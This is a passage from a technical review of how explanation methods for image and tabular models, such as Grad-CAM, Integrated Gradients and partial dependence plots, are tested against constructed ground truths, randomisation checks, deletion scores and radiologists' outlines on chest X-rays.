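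At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM marked both corners, though only one could affect the output. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also did worse on the disconnected grid than on the ordinary one. LayerCAM, which weights each cell separately, did not have this problem. The earlier four-cell example showed the same result, with cells in place of photographs.

Completely separate processing is artificial, so Rao and colleagues also tried partial separation. The convolutional layers process the whole grid together, but each classifier averages only the cells above its own photograph. Pixels just across a border can then have some influence, but the results were nearly the same as with complete separation. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) used partial separation with the larger networks VGG19 and ResNet152, and again found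 only small differences near the borders.

Methods that trace gradients back to individual pixels did almost perfectly on the disconnected grid, but this was almost guaranteed because a disconnected pixel has a gradient of zero and therefore a value of zero on the map. On the ordinary grid, the same methods put positive values outside the correct photograph nearly as often as inside it. Rao and colleagues also point out that their test cannot show whether a map is accurate within the connected photograph, because nobody knows which of its pixels the network used.

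### The choice of layer

Rao and colleagues observe that comparisons between methods are often unfair because Grad-CAM usually explains only the last part of a network, while pixel-level methods explain all of it. They therefore applied every method at the input, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer. At the last layer, two pixel-level methods, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient (which amounts to HiResCAM there), located the right photograph in the ordinary grid about as well as Grad-CAM. At the early layers, Grad-CAM located it poorly. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore comes from the layer where people use it rather than its formula.

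The noise in pixel-level maps may also hide useful information. When Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients maps for VGG11 with a filter 257 pixels wide, the maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Blurring also helped Input × Gradient on VGG11, but not on ResNet18. They suspected that the difference came from *batch normalisation*, a step that re-centres the values between layers and that their VGG11 lacked. Blurring did not help on a VGG11 with this step either. Results about an explanation method may therefore depend on a detail of the network that seems unrelated to explanation.

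The dead-zone result also depends on the network's design. An unaltered ResNet cannot have a dead zone like VGG16's because it uses average pooling. If the picture contains two dogs, both contribute to the average, so a map that marks both is correct. Rao and colleagues found the fault in ResNet18 only after replacing the single average over the whole grid with a separate average for each photograph.

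The score of 22.7 therefore does not apply to Grad-CAM at the last layer of an ordinary ResNet or DenseNet, though it is still a reason for caution with networks like VGG. The fault can also occur in a ResNet when someone takes the map from an earlier layer to get more detail, because the gradient there varies from cell to cell. Taimeskhanov and colleagues leave a theory of ResNet-like networks to future work.

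### Circles and squares

Researchers who use networks to study clouds, storms and other weather patterns often judge an attention map by whether it makes physical sense, which measures only its plausibility. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, therefore built a test for the geosciences in which they could work out the correct explanation. Each picture has 65 by 65 pixels and contains circular and square frames at random positions, and a convolutional network classifies it by which kind of frame covers more area.

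The network was trained on 450,000 pictures, an unrealistically large number, so that it would learn the rule almost perfectly. It classified slightly more than 99% of new pictures correctly. In a picture where the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180, the pixels of the squares should count for the answer "squares" and those of the circle against it. Pixels outside the frames should get a score of zero.

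Mamalakis and colleagues tested only pixel-level methods. On their example pictures, the correlation between each method's map and the expected one was roughly as follows:

| Method | Correlation with the expected map |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, combined rule | 0.8–0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients, Input × Gradient, Deep SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, positive parts only | 0.1–0.2 |

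*Layer-wise relevance propagation* starts from the output and divides it among the cells of each earlier layer in turn. If the rule for dividing it counts only positive contributions, all the frames come out positive, including those that count against the answer. The map looks clean and marks exactly the right objects, but half the evidence has the wrong sign. The combined rule divides the output differently in the dense layers and keeps positive and negative evidence apart. Grad-CAM in its usual form has no negative values, so it could at best show the frames that support the answer.

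In a second experiment, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that every prediction stayed the same. Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most forms of relevance propagation then gave zero to the bodies of the frames and marked only their outlines, because these methods multiply by the pixel value, which was now zero in the frames. A geoscientist could cause the same change by converting kelvins to degrees Celsius. Grad-CAM should be unaffected, since the adjustment leaves all the feature maps after the first layer unchanged.

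The expected map in this test is less certain than one based on a dead zone, because a network can reach high accuracy without counting pixels. It might compare the lengths of the outlines, for instance, and a faithful map would then emphasise the edges. Mamalakis and colleagues concede that the network only approximates their rule, which is why they wanted such high accuracy. A correlation of 0.1 is still hard to attribute to the network, but the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 means little.

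Mamalakis and colleagues then turned to a real task, counting *atmospheric rivers*, long bands of moist air, in snapshots from climate simulations. Experts had outlined the rivers, but the researchers did not treat the outlines as the correct explanation, since the network may use patterns outside them. This network was almost twice as deep, and the gradient-based maps were too noisy to support any firm conclusion about the network. This fits the warning about success on constructed cases, because Integrated Gradients had done fairly well on the circles and squares.

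### Testing the scores themselves

Outside such constructed cases, researchers have to grade maps with scores that don't require knowing the right explanation. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, used a constructed case to check whether those scores can be trusted. They placed filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The backgrounds had the same distribution for all six classes, so they could not help a network tell them apart. The expected map therefore covers only the shape.

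Four networks, three of them convolutional, reached about 99% accuracy on the shapes. Domeniconi and colleagues made maps for them with ten methods, measured how closely each map matched the shape, and checked which popular scores correlated with that match.

The popular score *Average Drop* came last. It dims the picture according to the map and measures how much the network's confidence falls; a smaller fall is a better score. A map that leaves the whole picture visible therefore gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also built a meaningless map with the value 0.5 at every pixel except two, and it scored about as well as real maps on both Average Drop and a composite score called ADCC.

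The score that agreed best with the known answer was ARCC, which they had designed themselves. It is the harmonic mean of three quantities, so one low value is enough to pull it down:

$$ARCC = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1-\text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

*Coherency* measures whether a map stays similar when it is recomputed on the picture it has masked. *Complexity* measures how much of the picture the map marks. *ROAD* compares the network's confidence after removing the least important pixels with its confidence after removing the most important ones. Raising every value of a map to the power 1/8 turns a small highlight into a broad one but keeps the pixels in the same order. ROAD depends only on that order, so it stayed at 0.71, while ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

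ARCC's lead over ROAD may be partly due to the test, since many of the shapes are small and ARCC gives higher scores to small highlights. On FunnyBirds, an artificial set of birds made of removable parts, the two scores did about equally well. The ranking of the map methods is also weak evidence about ordinary use, because Domeniconi and colleagues took the CAM maps from an early layer and did not include plain Grad-CAM. The finding about Average Drop is more robust, since it also gave the trivial maps good scores on ordinary photographs.

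### Planted shortcuts

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) made the background the easiest cue for a network to use. They cut birds and dogs out of photographs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A convolutional network trained on these pictures could then tell skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy when there was no animal, so it had learned to use the background.

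Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 heat-map methods, none from the CAM family, and the maps mostly revealed the model's reliance on the background. They compared each map with an ideal map that marks only the background, using a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture, scored below 0.1. Under a more lenient comparison, all 15 scored at least 0.78. That comparison weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background, so it mainly checked that adding an animal did not change the map much.

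The same study introduced a different fault by giving 10% of the training pictures the wrong label. For a mislabelled picture, the maps looked much the same whether the network had trained on the wrong label or the right one, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. A map shows the location of the evidence the network uses, and a dog's position in the picture doesn't depend on its label.

The sky and the bamboo were favourable cases for a heat map because the shortcut was large, visible and present in every picture, and the researchers knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, removed some of these advantages. They added a hospital tag, stripes or a slight background blur to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs, and each signal appeared only with one class.

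They first made sure that each network really used its shortcut. They took pictures that the network did not assign to the shortcut's class, added the signal, and counted how many it then assigned to that class. They called a network "spurious" if the share was above 85% and "normal" if it was below 10% for every signal. They then compared the heat maps of the two groups in three situations:

| Networks compared | Pictures | What it tests |
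|---|---|---|
| Spurious network against the ideal map | With the signal | Can the map confirm a shortcut that someone suspects? |
| Spurious against normal network | Without the signal | Would the map alert someone who suspects nothing? |
| Normal against spurious network | With the signal | Does the map raise a false alarm? |

The four pixel-level methods tested could confirm that a network relied on a visible tag or stripe, but they did worse with the blur. When the pictures lacked the spurious signal, the maps did not reliably distinguish a network that relied on it from a normal one. The methods were also prone to highlighting a signal that the network did not use, as Clark and colleagues later found with watermarks. None of the four was a CAM method, so the results do not apply directly to Grad-CAM.

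However, Grad-CAM would also have difficulty revealing unknown shortcuts, because a map can highlight a tag only if the picture contains one. If 1% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag and an auditor looks at maps for 50 chosen at random, the chance that none has the tag is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. A blur is even harder to identify, because a highlighted background could mean that the network uses its colour, its contents or its sharpness. An auditor who already suspects a blur can interpret such a map, but anyone else is likely to think of a more obvious explanation.

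In both studies, people also judged the networks using the maps. In the 2020 study, many participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong places, but they did not clearly reject the network. In the 2022 study, participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts failed to detect them with any of the methods.

For an auditor who suspects a tag, Adebayo and colleagues recommend computing heat maps for pictures that contain it and for the class associated with it. But their own check on the networks, adding the tag to other pictures and counting how many the network then classifies differently, seems better for this purpose because it measures the tag's effect directly and needs no heat map. Like the causal concept effect, this check is close to a partial dependence plot with two points. Heat maps would be most valuable for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had thought of, but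 they performed worst at this in these experiments.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes such a negative conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal an unknown shortcut, and argues that some may be effective. That may well be so, but a measurable difference between the explanations of a network that uses the shortcut and one that doesn't is not enough in practice. An auditor usually has only one network and has to recognise the problem without a comparison.

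### Known functions for partial dependence

The equivalent of a dead zone in a table would be a column that the model cannot use. Partial dependence and ALE both pass this test by construction because they give a flat curve for such a column, as in the earlier example $f = x_2$. Researchers therefore use simulations for a harder test, in which they train a model on data generated from a known formula and check whether the curve recovers that formula.

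Apley and Zhu scattered points closely around the line $x_1 = x_2$, with a correlation of about 0.97, and set the outcome to $x_1 + x_2^2$, so the correct curve is a straight line for $x_1$ and part of a parabola for $x_2$. They trained a large decision tree on these data and neural networks on a noisy version. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curves were much closer to the correct shapes than the partial dependence curves.

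Hooker and Mentch ran a similar test on permutation importance rather than on curves. The outcome was a weighted sum of features. Several features had equal weights, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9. In both random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair had higher permutation importance than the other features with the same weight.

A small tree shows where such errors come from. Take the rows (0,0), (1,1), (2,2) and (3,3) again, and let the outcome be $x_1 + x_2$, so that the four outcomes are 0, 2, 4 and 6. The following tree fits them perfectly. If $x_1$ is below 1.5, it predicts 0 when $x_2$ is below 0.5 and 2 otherwise. If $x_1$ is above 1.5, it predicts 4 when $x_2$ is below 2.5 and 6 otherwise. The curves for $x_1$ are then as follows, where the typical error is the root-mean-square distance from the right curve after shifting both to average zero:

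| Curve for $x_1$ | At 0, 1, 2, 3 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| Partial dependence | 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 0.71 |
| ALE before centring | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 0.50 |
| Marginal plot | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 1.12 |

ALE does best for $x_1$ by a small margin and ties with partial dependence for $x_2$ at 0.50. The partial dependence curve relies on predictions such as the one for (3,0), where the tree gives 4 and the formula gives 3. ALE uses fewer such predictions, which helps more when the points are dense and the correlation is strong, as in Apley and Zhu's simulation.

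But the right answer in these simulations is the formula that generated the data, whereas in the masked VGG16 it was a fact about the network. The tree's predictions jump between $x_1 = 1$ and $x_1 = 2$ and stay level elsewhere, and partial dependence shows this correctly. Both curves would recover an additive formula if the model had learned it exactly, so the gap between them in the simulations measures how much the model's mistakes away from the data affect each curve.

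## Tests that randomise the model or remove parts of the input

Most networks have no dead zone or planted watermark, so nobody knows in advance what a correct explanation would look like. Researchers can still test an explanation by replacing the network's weights with random numbers and checking whether the explanation changes, or by removing the parts of a picture that a map marks and checking whether the prediction changes.

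### Randomising the weights

Everything a network learns in training is stored in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that an explanation must therefore depend on the weights to help debug the network. For example, the gradient of the model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with respect to its inputs is $(w_1, w_2)$, so changing the weights changes the explanation.

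The *model randomisation test* computes a map for a trained network, then replaces the network's weights with random ones and recomputes the map for the same picture. One version randomises more and more of the network, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. Another randomises a single layer and leaves the others as trained. A companion test trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels and compares its maps with those of the original. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists three measures used in these tests to compare maps: the rank correlation of the values, a structural similarity index, and the correlation between summaries of the edges in each map.

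Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the randomisation tests because their maps hardly depended on the weights or the training data. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, so its failure must come from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every layer as it works back to the pixels. This leaves mostly the strong edges of the picture, which are there whatever the weights are.

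*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified produces different maps when the model's weights are randomised. For Integrated Gradients, the rank correlation with the original map fell almost to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

### What a pass is worth

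Yona and Greenfeld's *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues against relying on the randomisation test alone, because its outcome depends on the images as well as the saliency method. In a typical photograph, the object the network has learned to recognise also has the strongest edges. The maps from a trained network and a randomised one may then look alike because both highlight the object, even if the trained network does use it.

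Yona and Greenfeld made pictures that each contained a shape and a digit. They trained one network to name the shape and another of the same design to name the digit, and left a third network with random weights. Maps from plain gradients and from guided backpropagation both marked the object that determined the label, and both differed from the random network's maps. They conclude that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

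That conclusion seems too favourable to guided backpropagation, which outlined dogs that were useless to the model in Yang and Kim's experiment. But the original test is still open to the objection that a method can fail it on one set of pictures and pass it on another.

Binder and colleagues object to the design of the test. A map of random noise changes completely each time it is computed, so it gets an excellent score although it explains nothing. When only the top layers are randomised, the feature maps below them are still the trained ones. Suppose one location has the values 5 and 4 in two feature maps and another location has 1 and 1. If we draw the two channel weights at random with a standard deviation of 1, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 6.4 at the first location and 1.4 at the second. The more active location will usually stand out even with random weights, so some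 resemblance between the maps from before and after randomisation is to be expected and is not a fault in the method. There is also no agreed threshold for how much a map must change to pass.

Grad-CAM's pass shows that its map is more than a drawing of the picture's edges, but the map may still be wrong. In the earlier example with four cells, Grad-CAM marks a corner that has no effect on the score. That map still depends on the network's weights, because its channel weight comes from the gradients. Changing the weights that connect the used corner to the score would therefore change the map before rescaling, even though the map marks the wrong corner.

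### The same test on curves

Randomisation tests mostly concern heat maps, but Baniecki and colleagues ran one on global curves. They used three-layer neural networks trained on six tabular datasets: incomes, two sets of credit records, heart disease, diabetes and a synthetic set. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the weights of one layer after another, starting from the output, and measured how far each curve moved. They repeated this 20 times. The test is milder than the one Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues used, because the noise was added to the original weights and did not replace them.

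Partial dependence curves and marginal plots changed considerably. Accumulated local effects (ALE) curves changed much less, even when the noise had clearly reduced the network's accuracy. Baniecki and colleagues call ALE robust "in a bad way" and conclude that it does not pass the test.

Partial dependence was almost certain to pass the test because each point on the curve is an average of the model's own predictions. If noise changes those predictions, the curve will nearly always move. The ALE result is more surprising, because ALE also uses only the model and the data. Part of the difference may come from what the two curves measure.

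Suppose noise changes a one-feature model from $f = 0.2 + 0.1x$ to $f = 0.7 - 0.1x$, for $x$ between 0 and 1. The partial dependence curve rose from 0.2 to 0.3 before the change and now falls from 0.7 to 0.6, so it has moved by 0.4 on average. The ALE curve before centring starts at zero in both cases. It used to rise to 0.1 and now falls to −0.1, an average movement of only 0.1. By this measure ALE changed a quarter as much, even though its direction visibly reversed. If we subtract each curve's own average, partial dependence and ALE are identical here and both move by 0.05 on average.

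Most of the gap in this example is a change in the general level of the predictions, which partial dependence includes and uncentred ALE leaves out. The marginal plot also includes this change, and it too moved more than ALE in the experiment, which is consistent with this explanation. However, Baniecki and colleagues mention that people usually correct ALE by adding the model's mean prediction. If they made this correction themselves before measuring the distances, a shift in level would also have moved the ALE curves, and the explanation would fail.

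They also used a version of ALE that takes the exact slope at each row of data. Heavy noise may push a network's output close to 0 or 1 for most rows, with steep steps in between. The slope at those rows would then be almost zero, and the curve would miss the steps. The version with bins would not necessarily have this weakness.

The result is a reason to check ALE against ICE curves, but it does not show that ALE is unfaithful. A comparison that centred every curve and divided each movement by the curve's height would be more informative.

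### Deletion and insertion

The other kind of test changes the input and leaves the network alone. A *deletion* score removes the parts of a picture in the order of the map's values, brightest first, and records the class probability after each removal. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. An *insertion* score starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the parts in the same order, and the probability should rise quickly. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, express both as the area under a curve. In simplified notation,

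$$DEL = \int_0^1 f\big(x \text{ without } T_q\big)\,dq, \qquad INS = \int_0^1 f\big(x^{\circ} \text{ with } T_q\big)\,dq$$

where $T_q$ is the brightest share $q$ of the picture and $x^{\circ}$ is the blank or blurred version. A low deletion score and a high insertion score count as good. Both use only the order of the map's values, so they ignore how much brighter one place is than another.

Suppose a network's probability for "dog" depends on three patches. It gets 0.7 if at least one of the two ears is visible and another 0.3 if the collar is visible. A map can rank the patches in three ways that matter, since the ears are interchangeable:

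| Order of importance | Probability during deletion | Deletion score | Probability during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, ear, collar | 1, 1, 0.3, 0 | 0.60 | 0, 0.7, 0.7, 1 | 0.63 |
| Ear, collar, ear | 1, 1, 0.7, 0 | 0.73 | 0, 0.7, 1, 1 | 0.73 |
| Collar, ear, ear | 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0 | 0.63 | 0, 0.3, 1, 1 | 0.60 |

The order with the best insertion score has the worst deletion score. One ear is enough when restoring the prediction, so the collar should be inserted next, but lowering the prediction quickly requires removing both ears. Both scores are valid, but they favour different orders because a ranking of patches cannot show that either ear is sufficient.

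A partial dependence plot has no direct equivalent of these scores, because it doesn't rank the parts of an input.

### Pictures the network never saw

The main objection to deletion is that a photograph with a grey hole in it is unlike anything in the training data. When the predicted probability falls, the network may have lost something it relied on, or it may be responding to the hole itself, whose edges could resemble a window or a road sign. Filling the hole with a blurred version of the picture instead of grey softens the edges but doesn't remove the problem.

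Tests that remove parts of the input have the same weakness as partial dependence on tabular data with correlated features. Both extrapolate, because they rely on predictions for inputs that do not occur.

The argument that a model's behaviour on strange inputs is still its behaviour defends partial dependence better than it defends deletion scores. A deletion score is meant to test whether a map explains the prediction for the intact photograph, and the network's response to one with parts removed may have little to do with that prediction.

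Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called *remove and retrain*. They compute a map for every picture in the training and test sets, replace the pixels that the map marks brightest, up to a chosen share of the picture, with a uniform colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If the new network does badly, the map must have marked information that mattered. Because the network was trained on altered pictures, their unfamiliarity can't explain its poor performance. The test requires training a new network for every combination of method and share of pixels removed.

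But, as with Hooker and Mentch's retrained forest, the new network is not the one the maps were meant to explain. Clark and colleagues' cat and dog networks, for example, scored 0.92 with the watermark's help. Suppose a faithful map ranked the watermark first and the procedure erased it from every image without a trace. A new network would learn to recognise the animals and would probably score about 0.89, like the networks for which the watermark was uninformative. The small drop would suggest that the map was wrong, although it had correctly ranked the original network's shortcut first. The test measures whether the data contain a substitute for the removed pixels, even if the original network never used it.

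The removed regions can also indicate the class. If the procedure painted a grey patch over each watermark, the patch would appear mostly on dogs, and the new network could use it just as the old one used the watermark. Accuracy would then stay the same, even though the map had correctly marked what the old network used.

A compromise is to keep the original network and replace the removed pixels more carefully. ROAD, short for "remove and debias", replaces each one with an estimate based on its neighbours plus a little noise. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) use ROAD to remove up to half of the pixels in steps of 1% and record how often the predicted class stays the same. The filled areas look less odd than grey patches, but an image with half its pixels estimated is still not an ordinary input.

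### Reading the scores in two recent studies

Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition*, trained a small convolutional network to recognise the 38 hand signs of the Bangla alphabet. To find out whether the network used the hand or the classroom behind it, they scored Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on 200 test pictures. They removed pixels by blurring them and included a control that ranked the pixels at random.

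| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Average Drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

Both methods did much better than chance, and Grad-CAM did best on every measure. Its maps covered the whole hand and a little beyond, while the Grad-CAM++ maps, which a viewer might well have preferred, were sharper and fitted tightly around the fingers. Ahmed and Syfullah infer that the network uses the whole hand, so a map restricted to the fingers leaves out evidence.

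Average Drop exaggerates the difference because it favours maps that leave more of the picture visible. Deletion and insertion don't have this bias, but they run until the whole picture is gone or restored, and a map that is almost blank away from the fingers gives little information about the order in which to remove or restore the rest. Some of Grad-CAM's lead may therefore come from ranking more of the picture rather than from ranking the important part better.

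Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *AgroVisNet*, ran nearly the same tests on a similar network that identifies diseases of radish, potato and pointed gourd. Grad-CAM again beat Grad-CAM++ on the masking measures, with an Average Drop of 41.5% against 61.6%. On insertion, the two methods scored 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the random ranking's 0.902. On deletion, where lower is better, they scored 0.356 and 0.340, both worse than the random ranking's 0.225.

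Mandal and colleagues explain that a leaf fills most of the frame and shows signs of disease all over, so the network can still recognise the disease after losing one compact region. They therefore regard insertion and Average Drop as more informative for these pictures. They may be right, but they chose these measures after seeing the results, and these are the ones that favour the maps.

The random ranking may also be an unfair comparison. Removing pixels at random leaves speckles over the entire leaf, while removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM takes out one smooth patch. In a separate test by Mandal and colleagues, the same network stayed above 90% accuracy at four of five strengths of blur, but added noise reduced its accuracy to 67% at the third strength and 20% at the fifth. Speckles could therefore disrupt the prediction without removing anything the network specifically relied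 on. A better control would remove a patch of the same size and smoothness from a random place, for instance by using the map of a different picture.

Both studies also applied the randomisation test. They randomised the classifier and the network's final stage together, and report that the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform. In the sign-language study, that final stage produces the feature maps from which Grad-CAM builds its map. Eigen-CAM maps, which ignore the class score, would also have changed. The result shows that the Grad-CAM maps do more than trace edges, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but it is little evidence of whether Grad-CAM uses the later layers correctly.

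The two studies share two authors and much of their method, so they do not count as independent evidence that Grad-CAM is better than Grad-CAM++.

### How far the scores agree

With only a few scores, a study can reach almost any ranking. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, built a benchmark called LATEC to measure how serious this problem is. It applies 17 explanation methods and 20 scores to photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds. Eleven of the scores are meant to measure faithfulness. For flat images, they used everyday photographs, satellite pictures and retina scans, with two convolutional networks and a transformer. The table shows where some of the methods ranked among the 17, with 1 as the best:

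| Method | Insertion | Deletion | IROF | ROAD | Average of 11 faithfulness scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 8.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 13 | 14 | 2 | 5 | 9.5 |
| Score-CAM | 9 | 13 | 1 | 3 | 7.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 7.5 |
| Expected Gradients | 1 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 5.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 10 | 8 | 10 | 17 | 7.6 |
| Plain gradient | 15 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 10.7 |

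(IROF is a deletion score that removes whole segments of the picture instead of single pixels. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over several starting images.)

Grad-CAM appears mediocre on deletion and insertion but among the best available methods on IROF and ROAD. All four scores measure how the prediction changes when parts of an image are removed or restored.

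The tests remove parts of the input in different ways, which may account for much of their disagreement. Pixel-level maps, such as those from Integrated Gradients, scatter their highest values across the picture. Deleting those pixels leaves speckles, which can damage a prediction by themselves. ROAD smooths over the gaps, and Integrated Gradients drops from first place to twelfth. IROF removes whole regions, which suits the broad patches highlighted by the CAM methods. This explanation is a guess from the pattern in the rankings, but it fits the results on the leaves.

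Klein and colleagues also tested whether the faithfulness scores agreed on each method's rank significantly more than random ranks would. The scores did so in 56% of the combinations of network and dataset for Grad-CAM, 11% for Score-CAM, and all of them for Expected Gradients. On the ResNet, a method's rank varied between scores with a standard deviation of about 3.4 places. Only 14 of the methods work on a convolutional network, and random ranks from 1 to 14 would have a standard deviation of 4.0, so the scores agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

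Rankings carried over fairly well between datasets. They usually carried over between networks too, though less so for the CAM methods. Klein and colleagues rate Grad-CAM's faithfulness on images as average, and note that earlier studies had reached contradictory conclusions about it. They could not confirm Hooker and colleagues' finding that averaging maps over noisy copies of a picture improves the maps. They also stress that their benchmark compares the 17 methods with each other and doesn't establish how faithful any of them is.

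Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test that the plain gradient passed, but it has a better average rank for faithfulness and comes first on two of the eleven scores. Bommer and colleagues found a similar conflict between the two kinds of test in climate science. They trained a convolutional network and a simpler network to identify the decade from a map of one year's temperatures, and scored each explanation method by how far it improved on a random explanation map. They did not include Grad-CAM.

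Methods that multiply the gradient by the input, such as Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient, scored better on faithfulness and worse on randomisation than plain gradients and their smoothed versions. The multiplication probably explains both results. It turns a pixel's sensitivity into its contribution to the prediction, which faithfulness tests check by removing the pixel. But it also copies part of the input into the map even when the weights are random, because a pixel with the value zero always gets a score of zero.

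Even the two faithfulness scores used by Bommer and colleagues gave conflicting results. With ROAD, every method scored better than the random map. The other score measures the correlation between the map's values and the change in the prediction when random sets of pixels are masked. On that score, plain gradients and their variants did worse than the random map. A gradient's sign shows whether the output would rise or fall if the pixel's value increased. Masking may raise or lower that value, so the gradient's sign need not match the mask's effect. Bommer and colleagues advise researchers to decide which properties matter for their task before choosing a method.

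To try to end the conflict, Guo and colleagues prove that a map is optimal on ten common scores at once if its values predict the effect of every possible removal as well as any map could. The dog with two ears shows why such a map may not exist. Removing the collar lowers the network's output by 0.3 and removing one ear doesn't change it, so the collar needs a higher value than either ear. The collar and one ear must then have a higher total than the two ears. But removing the collar and one ear lowers the output by 0.3, while removing both ears lowers it by 0.7, so the two ears need the higher total. No three values can meet both requirements, and real networks have many features that substitute for each other as these ears do.

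Guo and colleagues instead train a separate network to produce maps that come as close as possible, and report the highest overall faithfulness across the ten scores on 12 tasks. Once trained, this network produces maps from the input alone, without using the model it explains. Replacing that model's weights with random numbers would therefore leave the maps unchanged until the explaining network was retrained.

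## Evidence from medical imaging and other applications

In most applications, nobody knows in advance which parts of an image a network uses. Researchers often test heat maps on chest X-rays because radiologists can outline the disease that the network should detect, which partly substitutes for that knowledge.

### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). They used X-rays from Stanford Hospital on which radiologists had outlined ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), three other radiologists then marked the same findings, and their agreement with the original outlines served as the human benchmark. One score, the *hit rate*, was the share of findings for which the heat map's brightest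 point, or the point the radiologist chose as most representative, fell inside the outline.

Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complex shapes, as one would expect given Grad-CAM's coarse grid. Grad-CAM did better when the network was more confident.

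In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun and colleagues (2021) compared eight saliency-map methods with specialised networks trained to locate disease from outlines or boxes. They scored overlap with the disease on a scale where 1 is perfect. For collapsed lungs, the saliency maps scored between 0.024 and 0.224, and the specialised network scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the maps scored between 0.160 and 0.519, and the specialised network scored 0.596. The task is evidently hard even for a network trained to do it, so the maps' low scores are weaker evidence against them. But the researchers also tested whether the maps changed when they randomised the weights, and whether separately trained networks gave similar maps. Every method failed at least one of their tests.

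The newest comparison is Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria's *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested it on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. On 520 of the Stanford findings, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

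The hit rate varied widely by hospital and disease. Across all the findings radiologists had marked, it was 0.541 at Stanford, 0.487 at the NIH and 0.327 in Hanoi. The map's peak nearly always fell on an enlarged heart (0.964 at the NIH) and almost never on a thickened lining of the lung (0.053 in Hanoi). But the heart is a large target, so even an imprecisely placed point would often hit it.

### What a miss means

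When the brightest point lies outside the outline, the map may misrepresent the network, or the network may be using something other than the disease. For example, patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain. If a network used the drain to identify collapsed lungs, a faithful map would highlight it, and these studies would count that as a miss. They therefore measure localisation, which depends on both the map and the network. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the radiologists had to show where the disease was, while the network had learned only to predict whether it was present.

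Grad-CAM's use of a single weight per channel can't have caused the misses for Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network, because DenseNet-121 ends in average pooling and one linear layer. Some misses may come from the map's coarse grid, which had only 10 by 10 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels. Others may occur because a cell beside a lesion has a receptive field wide enough to respond to the lesion. In the remaining cases, the network was probably using something other than the lesion. The hit rates don't show how many misses had each cause.

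When Chapagai and colleagues counted only the Stanford findings that the network had detected, the hit rate rose from 0.541 to 0.687. When the network detects a finding correctly, it therefore seems to rely on the disease more often than the overall rate suggests.

### Plausible maps beside wrong predictions

A doctor who sees a heat map beside a prediction usually wants to know whether to believe the prediction. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether the map helps with this. For each map they computed

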